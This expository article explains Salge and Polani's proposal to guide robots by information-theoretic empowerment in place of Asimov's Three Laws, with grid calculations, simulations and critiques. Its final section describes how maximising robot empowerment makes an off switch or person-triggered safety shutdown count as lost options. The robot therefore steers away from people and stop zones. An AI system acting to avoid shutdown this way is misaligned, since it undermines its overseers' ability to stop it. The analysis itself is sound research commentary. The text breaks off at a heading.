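# Empowerment as a replacement for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

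## Asimov's Three Laws and the measure called empowerment

The American writer Isaac Asimov devised the Three Laws of Robotics for the robots in his science fiction. They require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Empowerment is a quantity from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It measures, in bits, the most information that an agent's possible actions could pass to its own later sensor readings. Roughly, it reflects how many distinguishable futures the agent can bring about.

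In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, artificial-life researchers from the University of Hertfordshire, proposed that robots be guided by empowerment instead of rules stated in words. Such a robot would preserve a person's capacity to act, stay responsive to that person, and preserve its own capacity to act. The proposal is a heuristic that a machine can calculate.

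### The laws and "Runaround"

Asimov first stated all three laws together in "Runaround", a short story that the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in March 1942. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law had appeared alone ten months earlier, in the story "Liar!". In paraphrase, the laws run as follows:

1. A robot must not injure anyone, and it must not stand by while someone comes to harm.
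2. A robot must do what people tell it to do, unless carrying out the order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless this would break either of the other two laws.

In "Runaround", a robot's obedience conflicts with its self-protection. Two men on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to keep their life support running, so Donovan sends a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy does not return, and the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy forward only weakly. A danger at the pool pushes it back under the Third Law, which its makers had strengthened because Speedy was very expensive. The robot circles at the distance where the two compulsions balance, and a new order to return has no effect. Powell ends the deadlock by walking out into the heat and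 risking his life, which triggers the First Law.

Under the laws as printed, Speedy should have fetched the selenium, since obedience outranks self-protection. Speedy misunderstood nothing, but its behavior depends on how firm the order is and how great the danger is. The wording of the laws includes no such degrees, so Asimov had to put them into the robot's fictional brain.

Asimov later denied that the laws were much of an invention. He wrote that they describe what people expect of any tool: it should be safe to use, it should do its job unless the job would hurt the user, and it should stay intact unless the job or somebody's safety requires its destruction. In a 1980 essay quoted by the news service Inside Science, he held that a robot should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards as any other machine should". Salge and Polani summarise the expectations of tools as safety,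 compliance and robustness, and aim for these properties. They wanted to capture the intuitions that lead people to agree with the laws, and did not expect to reproduce the exact behaviour the laws prescribe.

### The 2017 case against rules in words

Salge and Polani argued that robots of their day could not follow Asimov's laws as written. A rule stated in words does not specify which facts are relevant to it, and working out the right scope and context was an old unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. The robot must also connect the words to what it perceives. A robot senses and acts on the world very differently from a person, so even a common word such as "harm" does not readily correspond to anything in its sensor readings, and engineers can hardly build a robot to avoid harm that it cannot recognise. The Second Law is harder still to implement, because a robot must understand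 any order it is given before it can obey it.

Salge and Polani thought that even if engineers solved all of these problems, the ambiguity of language would remain. Lawyers argue in court over what counts as harm, and people have spent decades interpreting the amendments to the US Constitution, even though the sentences are fairly simple. The robots in Asimov's own stories keep finding loopholes in the Three Laws.

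In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) had already searched the stories for problems of this kind. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins a control mechanism, because the robot is much stronger than a person. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Clarke also pointed out that a designer could define "human" by skin colour or accent, and the First Law would then protect only the people who fitted the definition.

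These arguments differ in strength. People mostly know what the law forbids even though its wording is vague in borderline cases, so ambiguity alone does not show that a robot that understood language equally well would fail. The argument from perception and understanding was stronger in 2017, when no robot could turn "do no harm" into behaviour, but language models have since reopened the question of whether one could.

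Salge and Polani set three requirements for any guideline that would replace Asimov's Three Laws. First, it should give the robot initiative, so that in a situation nobody planned for the robot can form new goals without having to fall back on stored responses. Second, it should help the robot choose among ways of finishing a job that are equally good as far as the job goes. Third, it should offer more safety than a kill switch that stops every motor, because stopping can do damage when the robot is performing a vital function, and safety sometimes requires movement. In the University of Hertfordshire's press release, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), Salge noted that some robots halt automatically when they meet resistance, but that a robot might need to move to clear a person's escape route or block somebody's path into danger.

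These demands explain why Salge and Polani looked for something that a robot could compute afresh in every situation, although a verbal rule could in principle meet them too.

Salge and Polani's proposal is more modest than a full replacement for the Three Laws, despite the title of their paper. They deny that their heuristics "give a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior", and they treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's mission. The proposal covers servants and companions but excludes robots that exist as self-preserving artificial life forms, for which other engineers had proposed separate laws.

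### Options as something to measure

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in the house, and without imagining how their lives might go with and without the corkscrew. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that these preferences share an element of preparedness: other things being equal, it is better to be in a state where one could do many things.

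The idea of turning this into a number dates from 2005. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a utility function, a score that ranks situations from worse to better, that would work for any organism or robot. Designers usually write a new one for each task. Organisms seem to pursue different things. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks rank in its group, and a person seeks money. Klyubin and colleagues observed that in each case, having more of the thing means having more options. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

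Salge and Polani quote a maxim of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." They also cite evidence from psychology. Martin Seligman argued in 1975 that people suffer mental health problems when their actions seem to have random effects or none. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith reported in 2013 that people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. Such findings make it plausible that empowerment tracks something people care about in their own lives, but they are not evidence about how a robot that maximised it would treat people.

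Von Foerster's maxim needs to be more precise before a machine can use it, because the number of available actions is a poor measure of control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result as far as it can perceive, so it has no control. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has two options, however few actions it has.

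So the count has to be of results, which requires a rule for when two results differ. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page visible but feels different to the reader. Klyubin and colleagues take the agent's point of view and treat two results as different if the agent's sensors register a difference. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

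### The loop and the formula

The calculation starts from a simple model of an agent in the world, called the perception–action loop. At each time step, the agent reads its sensors (S) and chooses an action (A). The action and the current state of everything else (R) determine the next state of the world, which produces the next sensor reading.

Empowerment measures how much of an agent's choice of actions can be detected in a later sensor reading. The calculation cuts the loop between sensing and acting by letting the agent pick any sequence of actions, whatever its sensors show. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had solved the same problem for communication lines. A sender puts in a signal, a receiver gets a possibly garbled version, and the theory gives the amount of information that gets through. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver, its actions are the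 signal, and the world is the line.

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a sensor reading S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between actions and reading is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

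Its size depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however good the line. Shannon therefore defined channel capacity as the greatest mutual information over all ways of choosing the inputs, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

E(r) = max I(A; S | r), with the maximum over all distributions p(a).

Here r is the current state of the world, A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The number of steps, n, is called the time horizon. In the standard version, the agent fixes the whole sequence at the start and does not react to what it perceives along the way.

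The formula also needs the probability of each later sensor reading given each sequence of actions. The robot estimates these probabilities with its forward model, which only has to cover the near consequences of the robot's own actions from where it is. Errors in the model carry over into the result. If a robot has not yet learned what its actions do in some place, the outcomes look random to it, and Salge and Polani note that the formula treats such ignorance exactly as it treats real randomness. The robot will therefore score the place low even if it has plenty of options there.

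### Numbers on a grid

When every action has one certain outcome, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Each additional bit of empowerment doubles that number.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless square grid. It can step left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. The five actions lead to five different positions, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Over two steps the agent has 25 possible sequences, but many of them end in the same cell (left then right ends where staying put twice does). It can reach 13 cells: the starting cell, four that are one step away and eight that are two steps away. Two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In general, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

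Walls reduce the number of possible outcomes because an agent that walks into one stays where it was. In a corner, two of the five actions have the same outcome as doing nothing, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A destroyed agent has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits because every action has the same outcome. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

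| Where the agent is | Outcomes in 1 step | Bits | Outcomes in 2 steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| At the end of a corridor | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Destroyed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Klyubin and colleagues also mapped a maze of ten by ten cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits on open ground, and two-step empowerment from 1.58 to 3.70 bits. Designers who use reward scores normally have to add a penalty for a robot's destruction and decide how large it should be. Empowerment needs no such penalty, because an agent that can no longer affect anything already has the lowest possible value, the zero in the last row.

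The horizon changes how much a position matters. Being in the corner reduces the agent's empowerment by 0.74 bits over one step and 1.12 over two. Looking further ahead takes much more computation because the number of action sequences multiplies by five with every step, reaching 3,125 for five steps and nearly ten million for ten.

In five steps on open ground, the agent can reach 61 cells, worth 5.93 bits. A fixed box on the grid blocks some paths, and the value near it falls as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it goes, the value near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the final sensor reading now includes the box's position as well as the agent's own. The formula needs no definition of a box. But if the agent can push the box and has no sensor for it, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere. The choice of sensors therefore determines which kinds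 of control count, and so serves some of the same purpose as definitions in a verbal rule.

Noise brings in the full formula. Take an agent with two actions, each of which should produce its own reading. With perfect reliability this is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now let the outcomes swap 10% of the time. If the agent chooses both actions equally often, both readings turn up equally often, and H(S) is 1 bit. Somebody who knows the action still faces a 90:10 gamble on the reading, and the entropy of that gamble is

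H(S | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The difference is 0.53 bits. This is the maximum, and the agent reaches it by choosing the two actions equally often. If it took one of them nine times out of ten, it would get only 0.21 bits through, which is why the formula takes the maximum. Empowerment depends on how reliably the agent's actions determine the reading, so an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of it. At 50% nothing is left, because the reading no longer depends on the action.

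In noisy cases like this one, a computer finds the best distribution by successive approximation, using the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Most real robots have sensors and motors that vary continuously, which require further approximations.

### Having an option and using it

Empowerment assigns a value to each state of the world. Salge and Polani describe a greedy agent that uses these values to choose its actions, looking only one move ahead. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and computes the empowerment it would have there. It then takes the action that leads to the highest value, or to the highest average value if the outcome is uncertain. An agent could instead compute the values of all states, pick the best one and plan a route to it, but most worlds have far too many states for that.

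The best distribution p(a) from the formula is used only to calculate a state's value, not to choose an action. This separates having an option from using it, which Salge and Polani illustrate with a cliff. An agent may prefer a place from which it could jump off, but it will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

On the grid, an agent at the edge of a cliff can stay, walk in three directions or step off. If its sensors distinguish all five outcomes, its empowerment there is 2.32 bits, compared with 2.00 beside a wall and 0 if it is broken at the bottom. The greedy agent will therefore choose the edge over the wall and will not step off. This depends on a correct forward model, since an agent that expects to land unhurt has no reason to stay at the top. Where the footing is uncertain, some moves near the edge might end in a fall, which lowers the average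 empowerment, so the agent keeps a little way back.

An agent of this kind aims only to keep its options open. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that it will not seek out the state a designer wants unless that state is a highly empowered one. A robot that must pass down a narrow corridor to deliver a parcel, for example, needs some other reason to enter it. This limitation is tolerable for a guideline that runs in the background of a task, and a designer can add explicit rewards for the task. That background role fits the secondary place that Salge and Polani gave to safety, compliance and robustness.

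Proponents of empowerment saw several advantages over a list of rules. The calculation does not depend on a particular task. The robot can carry it out from its own sensor data, and engineers can apply it with little change to machines with very different bodies. The result still reflects each robot's body, so it would change if a robot gained an arm that let it push boxes.

### From a workshop talk to the 2017 paper

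In its first years, empowerment theory mostly dealt with a single organism or robot and treated everybody else as part of the surroundings. Polani recalled in the university's press release that the group saw the link to Asimov when it "toyed with the idea" of using empowerment in more complex situations and noticed that it might address several of the original goals of the Three Laws. Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani presented the core of the proposal in 2014 at a workshop on guided self-organisation in Freiburg, Germany, under the title "Empowerment: a route towards the three laws of robotics". Two years later, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton used similar quantities to control a companion character in a computer game.

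The full argument appeared on 29 June 2017 in the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, which classed it as "hypothesis and theory". Empowerment, described as a "route" in 2014, was now called a "replacement", though Salge and Polani supported this with small simulations that they called proof-of-principle scenarios. They went beyond the 2005 work mainly by placing a person and a robot in the same world and measuring channel capacity from the actions of either one to its own senses or the other's. They picked out human empowerment, transfer empowerment and robot empowerment as rough counterparts to the First, Second and Third Laws.

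## Protecting people by preserving their capacity to act

Salge and Polani define human empowerment, their counterpart to the First Law, as the channel capacity from a person's actions to that same person's senses:

E_h(r) = max I(A_h; S_h | r).

This is the ordinary empowerment formula with the person's actions, A_h, and the person's senses, S_h. The state of the world, r, now includes where the robot is. A greedy robot takes whichever of its own moves, a, leads to the highest average value:

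choose a to maximise Σ p(r′ | r, a) E_h(r′).

The sum runs over the possible next states r′. Their probabilities depend partly on what the person does next, so the robot needs to predict the person's behaviour as well as measure the person's options.

### From harm to lost options

Salge and Polani do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Harm reduces what a person can do.
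2. A robot can measure the reduction as a fall in human empowerment.
3. A robot that keeps human empowerment high will therefore prevent harm.

Death and serious injury both reduce a person's empowerment, so a robot that tries to preserve empowerment needs no definition of "harm" to try to avoid them. A dead person can't affect anything, so their empowerment is zero. Someone with a broken leg can reach fewer places in the next minute than before.

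The same calculation covers harm through inaction. Asimov needed a separate clause in the First Law to stop robots from standing by while people got hurt. A robot that maximises human empowerment treats doing nothing as one of its possible actions. If a person is about to walk into a pit and the robot could step in the way, doing nothing would leave the person with low empowerment, so the robot rejects it for the same reason it would reject pushing the person in.

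The rule also applies when nobody is in danger. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled robots in one of Asimov's books that end up putting people in "safe containers". People in containers are safe but can do very little, so a robot guided by human empowerment would have a reason to let them out. Salge and Polani claim only that their heuristic "somewhat corresponds to the First Law" and gives a degree of safety.

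### The laser simulation

Salge and Polani tried the idea in a simulated two-dimensional room with a person, a robot and a laser beam. The beam stops the person from passing but doesn't affect the robot, which can block it with its body. In the model, the person senses only their own position. Salge and Polani put the person near the beam, calculated the person's empowerment for each possible position of the robot, and shaded a map of the room with the results.

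Human empowerment is highest when the robot is towards the right-hand wall, where it blocks the beam and the person can get past. A robot that maximised human empowerment would go there, even without being given the goal of helping anyone across. The values there are noticeably higher only when the person is close to the beam. From further away, the person could not get to the beam within the time horizon, so blocking it would not add to the places they could reach.

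Adding a beam to the square grid of Klyubin and colleagues shows the same pattern in numbers, although this illustration was not part of the 2017 simulation. The beam acts like a wall, and a robot that blocks the beam opens the ground again.

| Free cells between person and beam | Gain from blocking the beam, 1-step horizon | Gain, 2-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 bits (2.00 to 2.32) | 0.53 bits (3.17 to 3.70) |
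| 1 | 0 | 0.12 bits (3.58 to 3.70) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The area directly around the person scores low because a robot there would be in the way. On the grid, a robot in one of the four neighbouring cells removes one of the person's five outcomes and reduces their empowerment by 0.32 bits, as much as a wall would. The robot therefore has a reason to keep clear of people without any rule about personal space.

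When the robot is neither near the person nor in the beam, its exact position makes no difference and the map is flat, because the robot is too far away to affect anything the person could do or sense within the time horizon. This is a problem in practice because a greedy robot on the far side of the room has no reason to come closer, even while the person is waiting at the beam. No single step would change the person's options. The robot would have to plan a longer route or have some other reason to stay near the person. Salge and Polani meant transfer empowerment to supply that other reason.

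Salge told Quanta Magazine that the robot's incentive to block the laser grows when the person stands right next to the beam, as if to announce that they want to cross. But the calculation doesn't include what the person wants, so the robot would also block the beam for somebody who had stopped there to tie a shoelace. It would have the same reason to block a beam that a factory had installed to keep people away from a dangerous machine, unless its forward model predicted that the machine would injure someone within the time horizon.

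The simulation shows that a useful goal can come from the geometry of a room, without an instruction to remove barriers, but it is weaker evidence about harm. In the 2017 paper, the beam only obstructs the person, although Salge described it to Quanta Magazine as harmful. A model that tracks only position represents a beam that burns people the same way as one that just stops them. Salge and Polani also inferred what the robot would do from a map of values for one simulated person.

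### Harms that leave a person's options intact

Some harms, such as pain that passes without lasting damage, do not reduce what a person can do. If a robot pinches someone's arm and the person can afterwards do everything they could before, human empowerment has not fallen.

Adding pain to the senses the robot models does not solve this. Suppose a person on open ground can take the usual five actions or touch a hot plate that stings but does no damage. If the robot models only position, the person's empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with or without the plate. If the robot also models pain, the sting becomes a sixth distinguishable outcome, and the value rises to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Channel capacity depends on how many distinguishable readings a person can bring about, not on whether the person likes them. A robot dental assistant would therefore have a slight reason to withhold anaesthetic,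 since numbness reduces the number of readings the patient can bring about.

In their introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani use pain as an example of a useful stand-in for survival. A burned animal pulls back because it feels pain, without working out its risk of death. They present empowerment as a similar stand-in, a simple quantity that tends to correlate with an organism's long-term prospects. On this view, pain would matter because it usually warns of a loss. But people also mind pain for its own sake, and pay to avoid it even when they know it signals nothing.

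Similarly, a robot that humiliates its owner by mocking them in front of guests leaves the owner able to walk, speak and leave the room. A robot guided by human empowerment would treat the insult as harmful only if it could foresee consequences such as friends no longer visiting. Asimov's mind-reading robot made the opposite mistake when it lied to spare people's feelings.

An invasion of privacy may not change a person's calculated empowerment. Empowerment measures a person's options from that person's point of view, and a hidden camera changes nothing they can do or perceive. A blackmailer who later used the recordings would reduce the person's options, but the wrong began with the recording. The method also gives a robot reasons to watch people closely, because the robot has to know where they are and what they can do to compute their empowerment.

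A robot could even take away options that matter and replace them with an equal number of trivial ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a robot designed to empower one person whose goal it does not know. The paper proves that a robot maximising channel capacity could prefer an interface with vast influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have to one that let the person attain any of those goals. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and two goal-based measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The environments were artificial, so the rate is weak evidence about homes or hospitals, but the proof is enough to show that an empowerment score can be high even when a person has lost something they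 need.

The premise that harm reduces what people can do therefore generally holds for injury, imprisonment and death, but it is a poor definition of harm. Salge and Polani do not offer it as one, and a designer can add explicit penalties for pain or spying. But someone must then specify what counts as pain or spying, which is the kind of work that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

### How far ahead the robot looks

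Slow harm is a different problem because it does reduce a person's options, but only after the time horizon has passed. Smoking a cigarette, for example, does not limit what the smoker can do in the next few seconds.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, met a small version of this in a dungeon game, where a computer-controlled companion acted partly to keep the player's empowerment high. In one scene an enemy was about to shoot the player and the companion could kill the enemy first. It did so only while its look-ahead, counted in turns, was larger than the player's remaining health points. Losing a point did not slow the player down, so until death came within view, the companion's calculation contained no loss to prevent. (For the same reason, it sometimes shot the player itself.)

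Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model so that injury reduced the player's ability to act. In the new model, a player with health h out of a maximum h_max succeeds at an action with probability h/h_max, and a failed action has the same result as doing nothing. At half health, a player with five distinct moves has an empowerment of 1.00 bit instead of 2.32. After this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death, even though it looked only two turns ahead.

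Researchers defended modelling abilities as declining with health by pointing out that this happens in living beings, whereas characters in many games fight at full strength until they die. This assumption is reasonable for wounds. But smoking, debt and slow poisoning may leave a person's abilities nearly untouched for years, so a designer would have to write the later effects of each into the robot's model of the present, which amounts to telling the robot item by item what is harmful.

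Empowerment measured over a short horizon can also fail to reveal confinement. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that over one step, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. In the middle of a room of three by three cells, all five moves work, so the agent's empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as in the field. The values first differ at two steps, with 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field. At five steps, the agent in the room still has 3.17 bits, while the agent in the field has 5.93. A robot with a one-step horizon would therefore measure no loss of empowerment for a person in the middle of one of Salge's "safe containers" if it were three cells wide.

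The opposite error is to resist restrictions that bring benefits later. Salge and Polani mention environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. Surgery and quarantine work the same way. A robot that looks only a short time ahead would count only the restriction, and might try to free a patient from the operating table. Salge and Polani conclude that human empowerment is best suited to preventing obstruction and interference with immediate consequences.

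The formula allows a longer horizon, but lengthening it creates problems besides requiring more computation. In a maze of a hundred cells, an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead can reach every cell from everywhere, so all positions have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A robot with that horizon would have no reason to get out of a doorway if the person could eventually walk round by another route. A designer has to choose a horizon long enough to include the dangers that matter and short enough for everyday obstruction to affect the result. There may be no single horizon that does both, and Salge and Polani suggest that handling long-term effects would need new methods that work at several time scales.

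### What the robot must know about the person

Calculating another agent's empowerment takes more knowledge than calculating one's own. Salge and Polani write that, besides a good forward model, the robot needs to identify the human in its surroundings and know what that person can do and perceive. They call this a "proto-empathetic" view of the person's situation. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press article from the journal's publisher, Polani described the aim as making the robot "see the world through the eyes of the human".

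Salge and Polani admit that getting a robot to preserve people's capacity to act is not trivial. But they argue that once engineers have a reliable way to detect humans and a rough model of how humans perceive and move, the same principle applies in many settings without being rewritten for each.

Mistakes at this stage have moral consequences. If a robot's detector overlooks a child on the floor, the robot gives no weight to the child's options. Clarke's worry that a designer could define "human" too narrowly therefore applies to the detector, even though the formula doesn't contain the word. The robot's model of a person's actions can also be wrong. If the robot assumes that everybody can climb stairs, it will conclude that a wheelchair user can reach the upper floor without the lift, and may block the lift because the stairs are clear.

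The capacities the robot protects depend on which senses its model of a person includes. Salge and Polani observe that only mobility matters for an agent with position sensors, while the views it can reach may also matter for an agent with visual sensors. The person in the laser simulation had only position sensors. A robot using that model would move aside to let someone pass, but would have no reason to prevent an accident that blinded them but left them able to walk.

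Salge, Glackin and Polani also warn against modelling every sense in full detail. If an agent could sense its whole history of actions, every sequence of moves would end in a different sensor reading. All situations would then score the same, so the scores could not guide the robot. The designer must therefore leave some things out. For a robot's own sensors, Salge and Polani suggest keeping those linked to "capabilities worth preserving", and they say the choice of human senses matters in a similar way. Deciding which capabilities are worth preserving is an ethical judgement, which the designer makes before the robot calculates anything.

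### Danger against freedom at a cliff edge

How the robot expects the person to behave can determine whether it protects people or leaves them alone. The following example is hypothetical.

A person is at the edge of a cliff on the square grid. They can move along the edge in either direction, move inland, stay put, or step off and die. The robot can fence the whole edge or leave it open. It averages the one-step empowerment the person would have in each place they might be after their next move.

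Without the fence, empowerment is 2.32 bits at every position where the person is alive, because a fall counts as one of the five outcomes at the edge. The fence acts as a wall, so it lowers empowerment to 2.00 bits along the edge and leaves it at 2.32 bits at the inland position.

| The robot's prediction | Edge left open | Edge fenced | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves are equally likely | (4 × 2.32 + 0) / 5 = 1.86 | (4 × 2.00 + 2.32) / 5 = 2.06 | Fence |
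| The person will not step off, and the other four moves are equally likely | 2.32 | (3 × 2.00 + 2.32) / 4 = 2.08 | No fence |

The cliff, the fence and the formula are the same in both rows, but the robot restrains the person if it expects them to move randomly and leaves the edge open if it expects them to look after themselves.

The two predictions are extremes. Between them, the robot switches to blocking the edge with the fence when the chance of stepping off reaches about 11%. A robot that estimated the risk of a fatal fall at one in ten would therefore leave the edge open, which no responsible guardian would do. Over one step, the formula's penalty for death is low: death reduces the person's empowerment by 2.32 bits, while the fence reduces it by about a quarter of a bit. With a two-step horizon, and with all falls counted as the same outcome, the threshold drops to about 4%, so looking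 further ahead makes the robot more protective.

The case for leaving the edge open also depends entirely on counting the fall as one of the person's options. If the robot left it out, a person who never stepped off would have 2.08 bits with or without the fence, and the slightest risk would be enough to justify the fence. A fence at a real cliff might also spoil other things, such as the view or a climbing route, but these would count only if the robot modelled the relevant senses and actions.

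Salge said in *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* that people do not want to be "oppressively protected" by robots that try to remove every chance of harm. Human empowerment can provide this restraint, but only with a suitable model of the person. The random model would lead a robot to fence off many ledges that people use safely every day. Guckelsberger and colleagues started with this model as a simple default, and their companion kept away from the player because the player might shoot it at any moment. They corrected this with a "trust" assumption, which excluded player actions that were likely to destroy the companion.

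A designer could also trust people to protect their own lives, as in the second row of the table. This suits an experienced climber, but a toddler or a sleepwalker needs the fence. The robot would have to tell such people apart, and its mistakes would needlessly restrict some people and let others die.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, arrive at a similar dependence with their own measure, which is based on how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals. They expect, without formal analysis, that their robot would give someone the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them that way. They object that channel capacity ignores human error. This is true of the value assigned to each state, since the edge is worth 2.32 bits to both a sleepwalker and a climber. But the prediction of the person's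 next move can still account for human error, as it does in the first row of the table.

A more accurate prediction would not settle every case, because a person may understand the danger and still refuse the fence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may override what people say they want for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the right to decide what that good is. In the cliff example, the robot decides by comparing two averages, so a spoken refusal would matter only if it changed the robot's prediction of where the person will step.

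## The robot's self-preservation and the off switch

A robot can protect people only while it still works. As a counterpart to the Third Law, Salge and Polani propose robot empowerment, the channel capacity from the robot's actions to its sensors. This is the original formula with the robot as the agent, so people are part of the robot's environment and affect the result only by changing what its actions lead to.

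A robot that cannot act has zero empowerment, so the designer does not have to add a separate penalty for breakdown or list the ways a robot can fail. A flat battery, a jammed wheel and a fall down the stairs all reduce empowerment to zero, as long as the forward model predicts them. Salge and Polani add that a robot can treat falling empowerment as a warning of breakdown. They also point to earlier simulations in which controllers that maximised empowerment balanced a pendulum and steadied a bicycle. The programmers had not made staying upright a goal, but a controller has the most influence over what happens next when the pendulum or bicycle is upright.

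Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) argued in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that empowerment could give an artificial agent a value of its own, grounded in its precarious existence. The 2017 proposal depends only on the weaker claim that a robot maximising its empowerment will mostly behave as if it wanted to survive.

If someone switches a robot off for the night, and the night is longer than the time horizon, the robot's empowerment is zero, just as if it had been crushed. An ordinary off switch does not threaten the robot's existence, which Asimov's Third Law protects, but it does take away the ability to act, which robot empowerment protects.

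### The follower robot of 2013

Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) had already used robot empowerment on a physical two-wheeled robot that followed a co-worker around a room. A stereo camera tracked the person and a laser scanner detected obstacles.

The robot's software learned only how the speeds of the robot's two wheels change its position and heading. The team trained a statistical model of this on 950 recorded data points and tested it on another 706. They then computed the robot's empowerment in advance for regularly spaced points across the room. The resulting map had high values in the open and low values in corners and near obstacles.

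The engineers wrote the rest of the robot's behaviour by hand. To make it follow the person, they scaled the values on the map so that places closer to the person counted for more. For safety, they set all values within one metre of the person to zero. A separate circuit cut power to the wheels if the laser scanner found an obstacle dangerously close.

In the test that Salge and Polani describe, the robot went around the obstacles instead of through the narrow passage between it and the person. The grid from the first section shows why. In a passage one cell wide, an agent can only go forward, go back or stay, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, compared with 2.32 in the open. Over two steps, it is 2.32 bits in the passage and 3.70 in the open. The robot could have kept the same distance by staying directly behind the person, but the position it chose left it more ways to continue.

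In *Information-Theoretic Measures as a Generic Approach to Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), Salge, Glackin and colleagues saw a practical benefit when the person walked through a space that the robot could not enter. The robot started around the obstacle earlier than it would have without empowerment. This is sensible for a robot that follows a person, but the evidence is thin because Leu and colleagues illustrated the behaviour with a single path and gave no measurements comparing it with an ordinary route planner. The model did not include the person's behaviour, so the robot kept its distance from people only because the engineers had drawn a circle around them.

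The emergency stop would have halted the robot in front of an obstacle, so the calculation counted every move into an obstacle as leaving the robot where it was. The map therefore showed fewer options wherever the stop would act, and the robot steered away from those places. This avoidance is harmless when a wall triggers the stop.

### A shutdown that depends on a person

In 2017, Salge and Polani simulated a simplified version of the follower's room in which a safety shutdown turned the robot off whenever it was within a fixed distance of a person. Within that distance, the robot's empowerment is zero. Farther away, its empowerment depends on where the person may go next, because the person can disable the robot by walking up to it.

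Salge and Polani sampled 2,000 random paths that the person might take over the next three steps, and mapped the robot's empowerment under two assumptions about how the person moves. The more accurate assumption was that the person was heading for the upper left of the room. Under that assumption, the zone of low empowerment shifted in that direction and its boundary became sharper, although nothing else in the simulation had changed.

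A small calculation on the grid, which is not part of their simulation, shows where the sharpness comes from. Suppose the robot will be off with probability p before it can make its next move, and that its sensors register being off as a single reading. Its one-step empowerment on open ground is then

E = (1 − p) × log₂ 5.

A person is about to step left, and a robot can stand in one of two places, one on each side of them. If the robot considers both directions equally likely, its empowerment is 1.16 bits in either place, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it predicts the step correctly, its empowerment is 0 bits on the left and 2.32 bits on the right. Better prediction therefore lets the robot stay close to people on the side they are moving away from, and gives it a stronger reason to leave the side they are moving towards.

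### Why the robot avoids people it cannot predict

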